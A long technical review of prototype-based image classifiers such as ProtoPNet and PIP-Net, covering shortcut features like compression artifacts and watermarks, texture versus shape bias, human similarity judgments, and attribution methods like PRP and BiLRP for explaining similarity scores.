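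The two results are less contradictory than they look. Half of the benign skin photographs had no chart, so PIP-Net also had to learn what a benign lesion looks like, whereas every stop sign in training had a square. When Gautam and colleagues put the square on only half of the training signs, the network recognized 94.6 percent of the signs without a square. Nauta and colleagues also never retrained the last layer, which is the step that brought back the yellow square in the stop-sign network. The JPEG experiment is more like the stop-sign one because every photograph of a compressed species had artifacts, so deleting a few prototypes would probably not have repaired those networks.

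Bontempelli and colleagues retrain the whole network instead. A person marks the bad prototypes, and a penalty during retraining discourages the network from learning similar ones. After several rounds of this on the COVID-19 X-rays, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. On bird photographs, the method removed prototypes that had learned tree branches, but one species then acquired a prototype that responded to a chain. The person has to keep checking because a new shortcut can replace the old one.

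### Artifacts that inspection would miss

Anyone who looks at enough pictures can notice text, color charts and hospital beds. Gautam and colleagues studied another visible case, a photographer's watermark that earlier researchers had discovered in PASCAL VOC, a widely used set of photographs. The watermark appears on about 15 to 20 percent of the horse pictures. ProtoPNet's heat map covered both the watermarked corner and the grass around it, and only relevance propagation singled out the text.

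People can recognize all of these artifacts by eye, so the lack of a similar list for compression or sensor noise is weak evidence that prototype networks rarely learn these less visible artifacts. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that their result extends to the noise in MRI and ultrasound images, but they did not test it. *Robust-GCD* (2026) studies a different kind of network, which sorts unlabeled images into categories. It makes the related argument that if a corruption such as repeated compression moves an image's features further than its category does, corrupted images will resemble one another more than they resemble clean images of their own category.

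Few researchers have followed up on the JPEG experiment. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (2024) lists a measure of stability under JPEG compression among its planned features. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) includes compression in a test of how far each prototype moves in the ranking of scores, but at a quality of 90 percent, which is much milder compression than 20 percent. The test also changes brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise and blur at the same time, so a change in the ranking cannot be traced to compression.

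## Why does the network's similarity differ from a person's?

At least four causes could explain why prototype networks match a head to a stomach or learn compression artifacts. First, the training objective rewards any feature that separates the classes. Second, the backbone can map pictures that look different to nearly the same vector. Third, the backbone starts from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may rely on cues that people use less. Fourth, photographs may contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. Experiments on prototype networks support the first cause and part of the second, while the evidence for the other two comes mostly from ordinary classifiers.

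### What the training rewards

ProtoPNet's training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to minimize a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the training photographs:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep.

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. It averages −log(p) over the photographs, where p is the probability the network gives to the right species. A photograph with p = 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69.

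The cluster term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over the photographs. The separation term, Sep, is the same average computed with the prototypes of all other species, with a minus sign in front. Minimizing the loss therefore pulls one patch of each photograph toward a prototype of the right species and pushes its patches away from prototypes of other species.

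*This Looks Like Those* (2023) trains a variant of ProtoPNet with a modified cluster term. It gives cross-entropy a weight of 1, the cluster term 0.8 and the separation term −0.08. The negative weight presumably replaces the minus sign that Chen and colleagues put inside the separation term, because with both, the signs would cancel and training would pull patches toward the wrong species. At these weights, reducing the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right species by 0.05 lowers the loss as much as increasing the squared distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong species by 0.5.

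All three terms of the loss depend on the photograph only through its distances to the prototypes. Two backbones that produce the same distances therefore have the same loss, even if one computes them from the color of a bird's crown and the other from the leaves behind it.

Chen and colleagues expected the loss to produce a semantically meaningful latent space. They reasoned that if a prototype represents a concept also found in other species, photographs of those species will score high against it, which raises both the separation term and the cross-entropy. This is a good argument that training favors features specific to one species, but a person might not notice or name those features.

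Automatic pruning can miss prototypes that show background. It removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species, because these usually show background. But if only one species appears over open water, a water prototype's nearest patches would all come from that species, so the prototype would not be pruned.

The training objective can also make the network's similarity differ from a person's in both directions. It pulls photographs of one species toward a shared prototype, which can bring together patches that look different, such as the heads of a dull female and a bright male. It also pushes species apart, which can separate patches that look alike, such as the heads of two sparrows that even birders confuse.

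The experiments with compressed photographs and with yellow squares on stop signs tested this cause in prototype networks. In both, the network learned a feature that separated the classes but had nothing to do with birds or signs. The researchers changed the photographs but not the training objective, so these experiments do not show how much each of its terms contributes. To find out, one could train the same network with and without the cluster and separation terms and ask people to rate the matches.

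### Different pictures with nearly the same vector

A 224 × 224 color photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. With 128 entries per vector, ProtoPNet's grid has 6,272, so the backbone has to discard many differences between pictures. People also forget details, but the backbone may discard differences that a person considers important.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that an ordinary classifier can give nearly the same features to pictures of different things. They took a target photograph and an unrelated one, then adjusted the pixels of the unrelated one until its features just before the final classification nearly matched the target's. With a normally trained network, the adjusted picture still looked more like the original photograph than like the target. With an adversarially trained network, it resembled the target.

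In ProtoPNet, noise gave a bird's stomach almost the same features as a head, which shows this for single patches. In both experiments, a program had to search for the right pixels, so neither shows how often two unaltered patches have similar features despite looking different.

Projection then uses the same latent space to choose the picture that represents a prototype. Suppose the learned vector is at a squared distance of 0.010 from a patch showing a wing partly hidden by leaves, and 0.012 from a patch showing the whole wing. Projection selects the partly hidden wing, although a person would probably choose the whole wing to illustrate the prototype. The partly hidden wing may be a poor illustration of what the network's other high-scoring patches have in common.

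The human studies described earlier tested matches between prototypes and new images, so they do not isolate this step. Researchers could show people the roughly 1,500 candidates for a prototype, along with the prototype's highest-scoring patches from other photographs, and ask which candidate best represents those patches.

### Texture and shape

The backbone's ImageNet training may also make it more sensitive than people are to some visual cues, such as texture. The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which include the VGG and ResNet backbones that ProtoPNet uses.

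Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to create 1,280 cue-conflict images. Each combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

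This difference depends heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time. They also cite a network that processes only 9 × 9-pixel squares of an image, yet included the right ImageNet category in its top five guesses 70 percent of the time. Local detail is enough to do well on much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

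#### Problems with the cue-conflict test

The test images may have favored texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that the texture also fills the background, and that ResNet-50's texture preference rises linearly as the background becomes more visible. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises a network's shape score about as much as training it on repainted images does. This suggests that the score depends on the test images as well as the network.

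The percentages also leave out how well a network recognizes either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues note that a network with 8 percent accuracy on shape and 2 percent on texture gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 percent. Their new test of 6,000 images shows shape and texture separately, and ranks the correct answer among all of ImageNet's categories. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on the new test and 0.77 on the old one. But the researchers selected the new test's 20 categories, ten recognizable by shape and ten by texture, and a different selection could change the result.

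#### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of making cues compete. They cut images into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape, or into 6 × 6 tiles to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed images to weaken texture and converted them to gray to remove color. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images into 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

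| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Both people and networks depended most on local shape, which contradicts the idea that CNNs rely mainly on texture. But the basic ResNet-50 still differed from people. It lost about 20 percent of its accuracy when texture was weakened, while people lost 2 percent, and the gap was far larger when local shape was weakened. Modern training narrowed these gaps without changing the architecture, and CLIP came closest to people.

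Most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which probably makes the networks look more robust than they would on typical photographs. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, so part of the drop may come from those edges rather than the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no edit removes one cue perfectly.

#### Does this carry over to prototypes?

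Burgert and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to classify flowers and pet breeds, tasks similar to distinguishing bird species. Disrupting local shape again hurt performance most, while smoothing texture had little effect. Their networks for medical images depended more on color, and their networks for satellite images depended more on texture. The cues a network uses therefore depend on its dataset as well as its architecture.

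These results suggest that local shape matters a great deal in a ProtoPNet trained on birds, but this is an inference from ordinary classifiers. The importance scores of Nauta and colleagues cannot confirm it because they compare prototypes with one another, not cues across the whole network.

Burgert and colleagues also measured the effects of non-local means denoising, which Nauta and colleagues used to edit texture. It left about 71 percent of the measured texture, while the bilateral filter that Burgert's team chose instead left 52 percent. Both preserved about 80 percent of the measured shape. A stronger denoising setting would remove more texture but probably also more shape.

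The evidence that people favor shape comes from experiments in which they named an object after seeing it for a fraction of a second. But someone comparing a gray wing with a brown one has more time and a different task. They may reject the network's match because the colors differ, even if they name birds mainly by shape.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the category but are too faint or strange for people to notice. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to an image x. In a task with two categories labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes small changes to each image, chosen to lower y · f(x) as much as possible.

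Suppose every cat photograph contained a stripe pattern that shifted each pixel's brightness by one level, and every dog photograph contained the reverse pattern. The stripes would identify the animal perfectly, though no one would see them. An attacker who could change each pixel by two levels could reverse the pattern, so the feature would be useful but not robust.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers added faint noise to each training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category, and labeled it with that category. If the noise made the network classify a dog as a cat, the photograph was labeled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs well, so it must have learned something in the noise that also occurs in real cats.

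Classification training does not discourage a network from using features that people cannot see, because any feature that helps predict the class can lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless training changes. In a prototype network, a vector could come from a picture of a head, yet its closeness to other vectors could depend partly on something people cannot see in that picture.

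#### Replies to the theory

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how much these features explain. They trained networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, using one method that learns from labels and three that don't. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the worst of the four methods retained 31 percent of the accuracy it reached on the original photographs. With pictures containing only robust features, the worst retained 79 percent. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. ProtoPNet could still rely on these shortcuts, because its backbone learns from labels, first on ImageNet and then on birds, and the shortcuts work in that kind of training.

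*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so may be more interpretable than their noisy appearance suggests, while others are dataset artifacts unrelated to robust features. If the entangled kind is more common, a prototype that uses non-robust features may still respond to something related to the visible head. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features to categorize things if they could recognize them. A useful feature that people cannot perceive is not necessarily a mistake, but showing them a picture does not explain it.

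Some adversarial noise may not use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one set of network weights. The noise in the Head on Stomach experiment could use predictive features or exploit a bug. To test this, one could apply the same noise to a ProtoPNet trained separately from a different random start. If the head prototype also moved in the second network, the noise would more likely be using a feature that both networks had learned, and if it stayed in place, a quirk of the first network.

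The compression experiment is the closest test of this cause in a prototype network, but the researchers had deliberately added the artifacts. The idea that prototypes use invisible features in ordinary bird photographs is still an inference. Repeating the relabeling experiment with a ProtoPNet would test it.

### How researchers measure similarity for people

Researchers usually ask people to rate pairs of pictures or to pick the odd one out of three, in which case the remaining two count as the more similar pair. Picking the odd one out avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but the third picture influences the answer. A red and a blue cardinal may seem alike beside a truck but different beside another red cardinal. Researchers also have to sample the combinations, because a set of 360 pictures has 64,620 pairs and more than 7.7 million triples.

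*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) explains that people do not judge similarity as if they were measuring a distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people more readily say that a son resembles his father than that the father resembles his son.

Amos Tversky modeled this by counting features. The similarity of a to b is

θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has).

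In Tversky's contrast model of how people judge similarity, shared features raise the similarity of one thing to another, with weight θ. Features found only in the first thing lower it with weight α, and features found only in the second lower it with weight β. Suppose a son has six notable features, his father has ten, and they share five. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the son's similarity to the father is 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the father's similarity to the son is 5 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4. ProtoPNet's squared distance treats a feature missing from the new patch the same as one missing from the prototype, so it would not reproduce people's judgments exactly even if the backbone encoded only features people notice.

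Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with one based on Tversky's formula. Accuracy on a set of bird photographs rose from 36.0 to 44.9 percent when they trained only that layer, but just from 83.6 to 83.7 percent when they trained the whole network. These figures don't measure agreement with people, so they show only that a more psychologically plausible formula need not reduce accuracy.

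### How closely do current models agree with people?

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of models with people on 360 photographs of rocks from 30 categories. In earlier work, people had rated the similarity of pairs of photographs from 1 to 9. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, rated every pair on the same scale. For CLIP and ordinary image classifiers, the researchers computed the distance between feature vectors, much as ProtoPNet does.

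They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the pictures as points so that similar ones lie close together. They rotated each arrangement to fit the human one and checked whether the rotated axes matched properties such as lightness, grain size and hue. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

All the models captured lightness, grain size and shininess well. They differed most on red–green hue, where the correlation was 0.745 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for CLIP and 0.009 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's features may still contain color information. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed ten dimensions instead of eight, which suggests that its ratings reflected hue only weakly. Further training on birds may also make a ProtoPNet give color more weight, since color distinguishes many species.

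When similarities were averaged over rock categories, vision-language models agreed best with people, followed by CLIP and then ordinary classifiers. For individual pairs, agreement was modest for every model. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Agreement on individual pairs matters for prototype networks because users see those pairs, not averages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may agree more closely with people.

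How closely CLIP matches people depends on the test. It was nearly as robust as people when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, but the distances it computed between pictures of rocks barely reflected hue. A model can therefore match people at recognizing objects without matching their judgments of how similar two pictures look.

The rock study also tested a psychological model that resembles a prototype network. It predicts that people put a new rock in the category whose remembered examples are most similar to that rock. The model predicted people's classifications better with coordinates from GPT-4o or Llama 4 than with coordinates from human ratings, perhaps because the AI ratings were less noisy. This somewhat supports the idea that people classify by comparing examples, as Chen and colleagues assumed, but the model's predictions depend on the coordinates it uses to compare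 them.

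## Can a similarity score be traced to the features that two patches share?

A high similarity score could come from a bird's wing bar, the grass behind the bird or a pattern people can't see. Nauta and colleagues looked for the cause by editing the photograph. Other methods leave it unchanged and work backward through the network's calculations, dividing the score among the pixels that contributed to it. The simplest produce a map of one image, some link regions of two images, and a few attach words to the match.

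### From the score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a network's output and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit gets a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received 2 from one unit below and 6 from another, those two units get 1 and 3. At the bottom, every pixel has a share of the output.

Gautam and colleagues adapted LRP to ProtoPNet and called the result prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). It begins with one prototype's similarity score and takes three steps:

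1. The whole score goes to the grid position that matched the prototype best. The other 48 positions get nothing.
2. The score at that position is a single number, but the patch's vector has 128 entries. PRP gives each entry a weight of 1/(d + 0.0001), where d is now the squared difference between patch and prototype at that entry alone, and divides the score in proportion to the weights.
3. Each entry's share travels down through the backbone to the pixels. In the convolutional layers, only positive contributions count.

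The second step is the least secure. Suppose a vector had three entries, with squared differences of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The first entry would get 83 percent of the score, the second 15 percent and the third less than 2 percent. It makes sense to credit the entries where patch and prototype match, but an entry with nearly the same value in every photograph would always match, and so get a large share without explaining why this patch matched better than another.

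#### Tests with a yellow square

To check the maps, Gautam and colleagues took a random image and gradually replaced its pixels with those of a stop-sign photograph, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest. If the map is right, the similarity score should climb quickly. Averaged over 50 photographs, PRP's ranking did better than the ranking from ProtoPNet's heat map. The test also showed that two prototypes scored high even on random noise.

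PRP also showed why deleting prototypes had not stopped the stop-sign networks from relying on the yellow square. In a network trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the heat maps showed two of the ten prototypes responding to the square, but deleting both left accuracy on signs with a square at 100 percent. The PRP maps showed all ten responding to it, three of them weakly.

In another experiment, the researchers put the square on 15 percent of the stop signs and labeled those signs as speed limits. The trained network recognized only 1.0 percent of stop signs with a square. The heat maps pointed to a single speed-limit prototype. Deleting it raised recognition to 6.5 percent, and retraining the last layer lowered it to 2.5 percent. In the PRP maps, almost all of the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square. In both experiments, the PRP maps were consistent with what happened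 after the deletions and the heat maps were not. This is better evidence for the PRP maps than a sharper appearance would be.

One prototype's map is rarely conclusive, so Gautam and colleagues used all ten maps of each photograph to sort the training photographs into two groups. When half of the stop signs had a square, four of the five clustering methods that combine several maps separated the signs with a square from those without with over 99 percent accuracy. When 20 percent had a square, the same four reached 94.5 to 98.0 percent. A developer could then discard the altered photographs before training. This works only if some photographs of the class are unaltered, and none were in the JPEG experiment.

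#### What a sharper map leaves out

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* also uses PRP to picture prototypes, because enlarging the score map assumes that the backbone preserves locations. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, applied PRP to ProtoPNet's bird prototypes. For the western grebe, PRP highlighted the edges of the upper body, whereas ProtoPNet had marked the body or tail imprecisely. For the red-breasted merganser, it highlighted the beak, although the prototype's rectangle lay on the back of the head. They found that PRP tends to emphasize nearby edges, and that its extra precision did not always make the relevant part more convincing.

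PRP can show which part of an image matters, but not which property of that part. A map of the catbird prototype could mark exactly the right piece of wing without showing whether the green or the dots mattered. Each map also covers only one photograph, so it does not show which part of the new patch matched which part of the prototype's patch.

### Dividing the score among pairs

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image. BiLRP applies to similarity scores that are dot products, where the network multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors and adds the results.

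A tiny network shows the idea. Suppose two numbers describe each patch, its redness and its dottedness. The new patch is x = (1, 2), and the prototype's patch is x′ = (3, 1). The network has a single layer,

W = [[1, 0], [1, 1]],

which keeps redness as its first output and adds redness and dottedness for its second. The new patch becomes (1, 3) and the prototype's patch (3, 4), so their similarity is 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15.

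The 15 is a sum with one term for each pairing of a feature in one patch with a feature in the other. Each term is the product of the two feature values and the dot product of the matching columns of W. That dot product is 2 for red with red, 1 for red with dots and 1 for dots with dots.

| | Prototype's redness (3) | Prototype's dottedness (1) |
|---|---|---|
| New patch's redness (1) | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
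| New patch's dottedness (2) | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The four contributions add up to 15. Because the second output mixes dots and redness, six of those points come from matching the new patch's dots with the prototype's redness, which no person would call a shared feature.

Separate maps of the two patches would hide this because they would show only the row and column totals, which are 7 and 8 for the new patch and 12 and 3 for the prototype's. Contributions of 4, 3, 8 and 0 would give the same totals, but the 0 would mean that the dots in the two patches had not matched at all.

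#### Deep networks

A deep network has no single matrix W, so BiLRP makes an LRP map of each image for every output entry, multiplies the two maps' values for each pair of features, and adds up the products over all output entries. In the example, the first output comes entirely from redness, which contributes 1 in the new patch and 3 in the prototype's, so the red–red pair gets 3. The second output gives the four pairs 3, 1, 6 and 2, with red–red first. The sums are 6, 1, 6 and 2, as before.

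With 128 output entries, this takes 256 LRP maps for each pair of images. Eberle and colleagues reduce the computation by randomly projecting the network's features onto 100 dimensions. They also prove that the contributions add up exactly to the score in networks that use ReLU units, a common type, and have no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums). Many image networks do have bias terms, so their contributions may add up to slightly more or less than the score.

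Nobody knows the true explanation of a similarity score in a large network, so Eberle and colleagues trained a small one to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are obvious. BiLRP recovered these pairs better than three simpler methods did. This is a fair test of BiLRP's arithmetic, but matching digits is much easier than comparing two images of birds.

They then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Two photographs of birds scored as similar partly because of the birds' eyes, which a person might accept. In another pair, each photograph showed a large animal, but the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one of them. The network also scored two old astronomical illustrations as similar despite a rotation, mostly by matching parts that had not moved, such as the border.

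The last layer before the classifier also relied on few features. On faces, its similarities came mainly from the eyes or nose, while a middle layer's came from more of the face. A simple classifier distinguishing 605 people was 62 percent accurate with the middle layer's features and 19 percent accurate with the last layer's. ProtoPNet also takes its vectors from the end of a backbone's convolutional layers. Further training on birds changes those layers, but much of the patch the user sees might still have little effect on a prototype's similarity score.

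BiLRP can show which places in two images match. The features in the toy example were properties, so the table listed properties. In a real network the features are pixels, which the researchers group into small squares. A line from one bird's throat to another's shows that the throats matched, but not whether color or feather texture was responsible.

### From a dot product to ProtoPNet's score

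The method suits dot products because every term multiplies one number from each image, so each term belongs to a pair. ProtoPNet's score is the logarithm of a ratio that depends on a squared distance, which has no such structure. For vectors a and b, the squared distance is

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b).

Only the last term involves both images. In the example, the squared distance is 10 + 25 − 30 = 5. A larger dot product does not always mean a smaller distance. Tripling the new patch's vector to (3, 9) raises the dot product from 15 to 45 and the squared distance from 5 to 25. A BiLRP explanation of the dot product could therefore assign a pair of regions a similarity that ProtoPNet's score does not reflect.

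Dividing the distance among features does not trace the similarity score to the features two patches share, because distance measures only differences. Two identical patches match perfectly, but their distance is 0, so there is nothing to divide.

A more promising approach is to combine PRP and BiLRP. PRP's second step would divide the score among the 128 entries, LRP would trace each entry back through both photographs, and BiLRP's multiplication would combine the maps into scores for pairs of locations. This requires projection, because without it the prototype has no source photograph to trace. The score's formula does not determine PRP's weights, so a different weighting rule could point to different pairs. The combination would have to be tested on a network with known matches, as Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP with digits.

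Networks that use cosine similarity are easier to explain, since the cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the example, that product is 15.8, so the contributions become 0.38, 0.06, 0.38 and 0.13, which add up to a cosine of 0.95.

### Hidden shortcuts in pretrained models

Many newer prototype networks start from backbones trained without category labels, such as CLIP. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) used BiLRP to find out what such models match. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, reports that the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

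PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images, correctly represented two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like marks on both images. A classifier built on these features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent overall, but 75.2 percent on images from the collection that contained all the COVID-19 cases. In that collection, it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the images without COVID-19.

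They also tested the original CLIP and two models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, that learn by matching altered copies of the same picture. CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photographs, while the other two models matched the trucks. In pictures of fish, all three matched the people instead of the fish. The researchers then added the logo to every truck picture in the test set and kept only the fish pictures that contained people, so that these shortcuts no longer helped. The table gives the percentage accuracy of simple classifiers built on each model.

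| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with the logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy on trucks, as the maps suggested. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos recovered to 85.0 percent. This intervention supports the BiLRP finding.

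The fish results match the maps less closely. CLIP lost 2.7 points, little more than the 2.0 points lost by the model trained with labels, although BiLRP had shown CLIP matching faces. A classifier can give weight to entries of the vector that contribute little to the overall similarity, so a map of a similarity score can reveal a shortcut without showing how much it harms the final decision. The same holds for ProtoPNet, whose last layer weights each prototype's score. The models in this experiment date from around 2020 and 2021, so newer ones may rely on different shortcuts.

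#### Separating fine from coarse patterns

Kauffmann and colleagues also divided a score among properties, in a loose sense, without editing the image. They studied a model that detects defects in manufactured products by measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance between pictures. Before the first layer, they inserted a mathematical step that converts the picture into coarse and fine patterns and back again. The step leaves the output unchanged but lets relevance propagation assign shares of the score to the patterns as well as to the pixels.

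Part of the model's score came from fine patterns in irrelevant background. This suggested that the model would fail without them, so the researchers tested it with a resizing method that smooths the picture. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, even though image quality had improved. Blurring the model's input largely fixed the problem.

The conversion is the same type that JPEG uses, so it could suit the compression problem. Placed in front of a ProtoPNet's backbone, it might show that a head prototype's score depended on fine patterns that a person would overlook. But like the texture edit, it would not distinguish compression artifacts from feather detail.

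### Putting words on a match

A word such as "yellow" can name the property of a throat that a map does not identify. Models such as CLIP make this possible by placing pictures and phrases in the same space. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends pairwise explanation to such models, linking parts of a caption to regions of an image. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) cites extensive user studies which found that people need to see these text-region pairs to understand complex models that combine images and text.

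These links connect a supplied phrase to a place in the picture. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares scores for pairs of words and image patches with where people look. Agreement with people's gaze supports the link between word and place, but a model can give a throat patch a high score for reasons other than those that draw people's gaze there.

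#### Naming prototypes after training

In *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, Wan, Wang and Chen (2024) labeled each prototype with an attribute, such as "black nape". Their network, SPANet, scores patches with ProtoPNet's formula but uses CLIP as its backbone. They trained the network further on captioned bird photographs and a list of 112 attributes before labeling the prototypes. In one explanation, the network identifies a parakeet auklet by its black nape, its white belly and a bill shorter than its head.

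The labels often sounded right, but the network sometimes attached them to the wrong part of the bird, such as putting "blue forehead" or "multi-color tail" on a patch that showed something else. Wan and colleagues attribute this to weak information about location, since the attributes describe whole photographs and not parts of them. Another possible source of error is that if more than half of a species' photographs had an attribute, the researchers assigned it to all of them, including photographs where the part was hidden or looked different.

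In a test of the labels, 15 people chose the most convincing explanation from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and SPANet, or answered "None". Without labels, they chose SPANet 33 percent of the time and ProtoPNet 36 percent. With labels, they chose SPANet 43 percent of the time and ProtoPNet 37 percent. When the labels included more complex phrases, some of which named the wrong part, SPANet's share fell by about 10 points, back to roughly its level without labels.

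The participants evidently noticed wrong labels, but the study measured how convincing people found an explanation, not whether the network used the named feature. A patch labeled "yellow throat" can show a yellow throat while its score depends on the feathers' texture, and people would still find the label correct and the explanation convincing. Color labels may be especially unreliable, because the rock study found that distances between CLIP's vectors barely reflected hue, though SPANet's further training may have reduced this problem.

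Editing the image, as Nauta and colleagues do, would test the label "yellow throat" directly. If the yellow throat is the reason for the match, shifting its hue should lower the score sharply. Low scores for photographs of yellow-throated birds would also count against the label. Wan and colleagues report neither test.

Some prototypes may not have a single correct name. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a prototype in PIP-Net that responds to both throats and heads, in different colors, so neither "throat" nor "head" would fit all of its matches. The paper's method splits such prototypes into separate ones, which should happen before anyone names them.

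#### Starting from the words

*ProtoLIP* (2026) uses a language model to sort the words in the training descriptions into families, and gives each family its own bank of prototypes. For example, "man", "woman" and "child" share the "human" bank. When a user enters a description, the program looks for words from these families and uses only the matching banks. The complete description then determines how much each prototype counts.

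The word therefore constrains the match instead of describing it afterward, but it names a whole bank of prototypes, not what each one responds to. The evidence for the design is how accurately it locates the described object. Accuracy improved most on descriptions that contained a listed word and stayed about the same on the rest, where all prototypes could contribute. Finding the person in a picture is a good check that the "human" bank responds to people, but it does not show whether a prototype in that bank responds to their faces, clothes or outlines.

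## Do networks designed for clearer prototypes close the gap?

Most methods described so far are meant to explain prototypes after a network has learned them. Several groups have instead redesigned the network so that its prototypes are clearer from the start. This is more ambitious than adversarial training or random JPEG compression, which keep ProtoPNet's design and make the network less sensitive to one kind of change.

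### Training two views of a patch to share a prototype

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, suspect that the semantic gap arises mainly because earlier prototype networks were trained on the assumption that pictures of the same class should share the same prototypes. In their example, a network sorts clip-art scenes by whether the children in them are happy, and the children are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training pulls all the happy scenes toward the same prototypes, so the network may learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog. A sun would then get a high similarity score with a dog. The network could classify every scene correctly, but its explanations would make no sense to a person.

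PIP-Net therefore starts learning its prototypes without class labels. For each training photograph, a program makes two altered versions, for example by rotating or shearing it. The backbone gives every patch a list of scores, one per prototype, and a softmax makes each list add up to 1. An alignment loss then compares the two versions of each patch:

alignment loss = average over patches of −log(z′ · z″),

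where z′ and z″ are the two lists of scores, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results.

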